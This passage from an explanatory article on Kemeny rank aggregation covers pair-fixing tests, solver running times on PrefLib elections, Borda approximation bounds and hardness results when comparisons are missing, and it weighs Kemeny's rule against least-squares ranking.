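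The lopsided cycle from earlier (two ballots ABC, two CAB, one BCA) shows how this test works. A beats B by three votes, B beats C by one and C beats A by one. Suppose an order has B above A with C in between. Moving B to the bottom turns BCA into CAB, which gains three votes on A against B and loses only one on B against C. If nothing is between them, swapping A and B gains three votes. A is therefore above B in every Kemeny order, although both belong to a cycle. The test cannot settle the other two pairs, on which the two Kemeny orders, ABC and CAB, disagree.

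Fixing the order of one pair also limits which alternatives can be ranked between the members of other pairs, so a second round of the test often fixes more pairs. The remaining alternatives fall into blocks that a solver can handle separately.

### Running times

Phung and Hamel tried this on the complete rankings in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, using a MacBook Air and the commercial solver Gurobi. They report results for 5,312 elections with at least 20 alternatives, excluding those that the extended Condorcet criterion settled almost completely. Gurobi solved each of these within the limit of 300 seconds of solver time, and only four other elections exceeded it. The table gives average times for the elections in which voters agreed least. The comparison method used the same solver but fixed the order of pairs using only the extended Condorcet criterion.

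| Alternatives | Elections | Pairs fixed in advance | Time | Time with the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–120 | 51 | 76% | 0.9 s | 10 s |
| 121–160 | 36 | 75% | 2.0 s | 27 s |
| 161–700 | 199 | 97% | 2.2 s | 41 s |
| 321–1,080, with a block of more than 200 | 569 | 96% | 3.5 s | not tried |

These elections had few voters, about 15 on average in the last row, so the clear majorities that large electorates produce do not fully explain why they are easy to solve.

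In simulations, the method breaks down as voters' accuracy approaches chance. With 500 alternatives and ten voters who ordered neighbours correctly 54% of the time, Phung and Hamel fixed 99.5% of the pairs, and the largest remaining block had 39 alternatives on average. When the voters were right only 51% of the time, the method still fixed 95% of the pairs, but the more than 6,000 undecided pairs connected 498 of the 500 alternatives in a single block.

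Ali and Meilă had found a similar pattern in 2012, when they compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms. They distinguished elections with strong, weak and no consensus. Integer programming was among the best choices for weak consensus, the case they found most interesting. The exact order is hardest to find when there is no consensus, but it is also least useful then, because many very different orders fit almost equally well.

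### Orders that are nearly optimal

A user who can't wait for the exact order can use one with slightly more disagreements. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that on complete data the Borda order never has more than five times as many disagreements as the Kemeny order. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) extends the result to problems in which some pairs must keep a given order. The argument is short. Let K be the smallest possible number of disagreements per voter, and let t(x) be the sum, over all pairs containing x, of the share of votes against x.

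1. The Kemeny order has some number of alternatives above x. This number differs from t(x) by at most the disagreements per voter on pairs that include x. Each pair includes two alternatives, so the differences add up to at most 2K.
2. The Borda order sorts the alternatives by t(x), and no other order has places closer to these totals. Its differences therefore also add up to at most 2K.
3. Between the two orders, the alternatives move by at most 4K places in total. The number of pairs on which two orders disagree is never larger than the total number of places moved.
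4. Each of those pairs adds at most one disagreement per voter, so the Borda order has at most K + 4K = 5K.

In practice the gap is usually much smaller. In the five-voter profile, the Borda order has five disagreements and the Kemeny order has four. On the three ballots of Peters's switch, the Borda count gives A 9 points, B and D 8 each, C and E 7 each, and F 6. The Borda order then has 19 to 21 disagreements, depending on how one breaks the ties, and the minimum is 18.

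But a constant factor is a weak guarantee for elections, because most disagreements are unavoidable. If every majority is 3:2, even the reverse of the Kemeny order has at most 1.5 times as many disagreements. In the hard three-voter elections, where every pair splits 2:1, every order is within a factor of two of the minimum. Choosing the submitted ballot that disagrees least with the others also guarantees a factor of two in any election. The Borda guarantee is more meaningful when each pair has been compared only once, because some order might then contradict almost none of the comparisons.

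Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy proved in 2007 that, on complete data, a polynomial-time method can get within any fixed tolerance of the optimum, say 1%. The running time rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks. An order within 1% of the optimum can still differ from the Kemeny order in important places. In an election with 100 alternatives, for example, the order of the top two may affect only a tiny fraction of the total disagreement.

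It is often useful to split the problem into small blocks and solve each one exactly. Phung and Hamel did this in one of their simulations with 50 alternatives, solving blocks of up to 16 alternatives and joining the results. Their best version of the method found a Kemeny order in all 100 elections with 20 voters, but in only 26 with five voters. They also report that ranking the alternatives by how many opponents they beat tends to give fewer disagreements than the Borda order.

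### Missing comparisons remove the guarantees

The results of Coppersmith and colleagues and of Kenyon-Mathieu and colleagues apply only when every pair has been compared. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra showed in 2008 that if some comparisons may be missing and the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a constant-factor approximation. The conjecture states that approximately solving a certain kind of constraint puzzle is NP-hard.

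Even if a user knows that some order contradicts only a tiny fraction of the comparisons, finding one that contradicts noticeably less than half is as hard as solving the puzzle. A random order contradicts half on average. If the best order contradicts 1% of the comparisons, a fast method may therefore contradict about 50 times as many. This ratio has no upper limit, because the best order's share can be arbitrarily small.

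The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a formal version for Lean. With this proof, the theorem of Guruswami and colleagues holds unconditionally. They convert each puzzle into a ranking problem in polynomial time, so getting within any constant factor of the best order is NP-hard. A fast method for this could exist only if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

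This result doesn't apply to complete ballots only because the total includes the unavoidable disagreements. With enough voters, the majorities can form any set of arrows, with every other pair tied. Finding a ranking whose total margin of overturned majorities is within a constant factor of the smallest is then as hard as it is with missing comparisons.

Least squares can handle missing comparisons, which make its equations sparser and often faster to solve, provided the graph of comparisons is reasonably well connected. A poor choice of which items to compare affects the standard errors of the scores more than the computing time.

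### Is cost still a reason to choose least squares?

A computer can usually find the Kemeny ranking of 20 job applicants within seconds, or even of several hundred alternatives if the ballots are reasonably consistent. Jiang and colleagues presented HodgeRank in 2011 partly as a way around the NP-hardness of Kemeny's rule, but for most elections and committee decisions that is no longer a strong reason to prefer it. The choice between the methods should then depend on what the ranking is for.

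Running time still matters when an analyst has to repeat the calculation many times. At 3.5 seconds each, 10,000 refits for a significance test would take almost ten hours, while least squares on the same data would take minutes at most. Running time also matters for very large and sparse collections of comparisons. The short times above come from complete rankings, and they don't show how well the solvers would work on thousands of products when each customer has compared only two or three.

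Verification is a separate problem in public elections. A losing candidate can recount Borda points but must trust a solver to have found the best Kemeny order, and Phung and Hamel warn that rounding can cause commercial solvers to return slightly worse orders on difficult data. An order that reaches the lower bound from the fractional problem must be optimal. This often happens, and officials could then publish the proof with the result. When the order does not reach the bound, observers may have to repeat the whole search.

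Even where least squares takes much less computing than Kemeny's rule, it doesn't approximate Kemeny's answer, which is the order that contradicts the fewest judgements. On Zwicker's purely cyclic data, finding the best division into three levels is NP-hard, while least squares immediately gives every alternative a score of zero. This saves a great deal of computing for a user who thinks cycles should be ignored, but a user who wants Kemeny's order still has to search for it.
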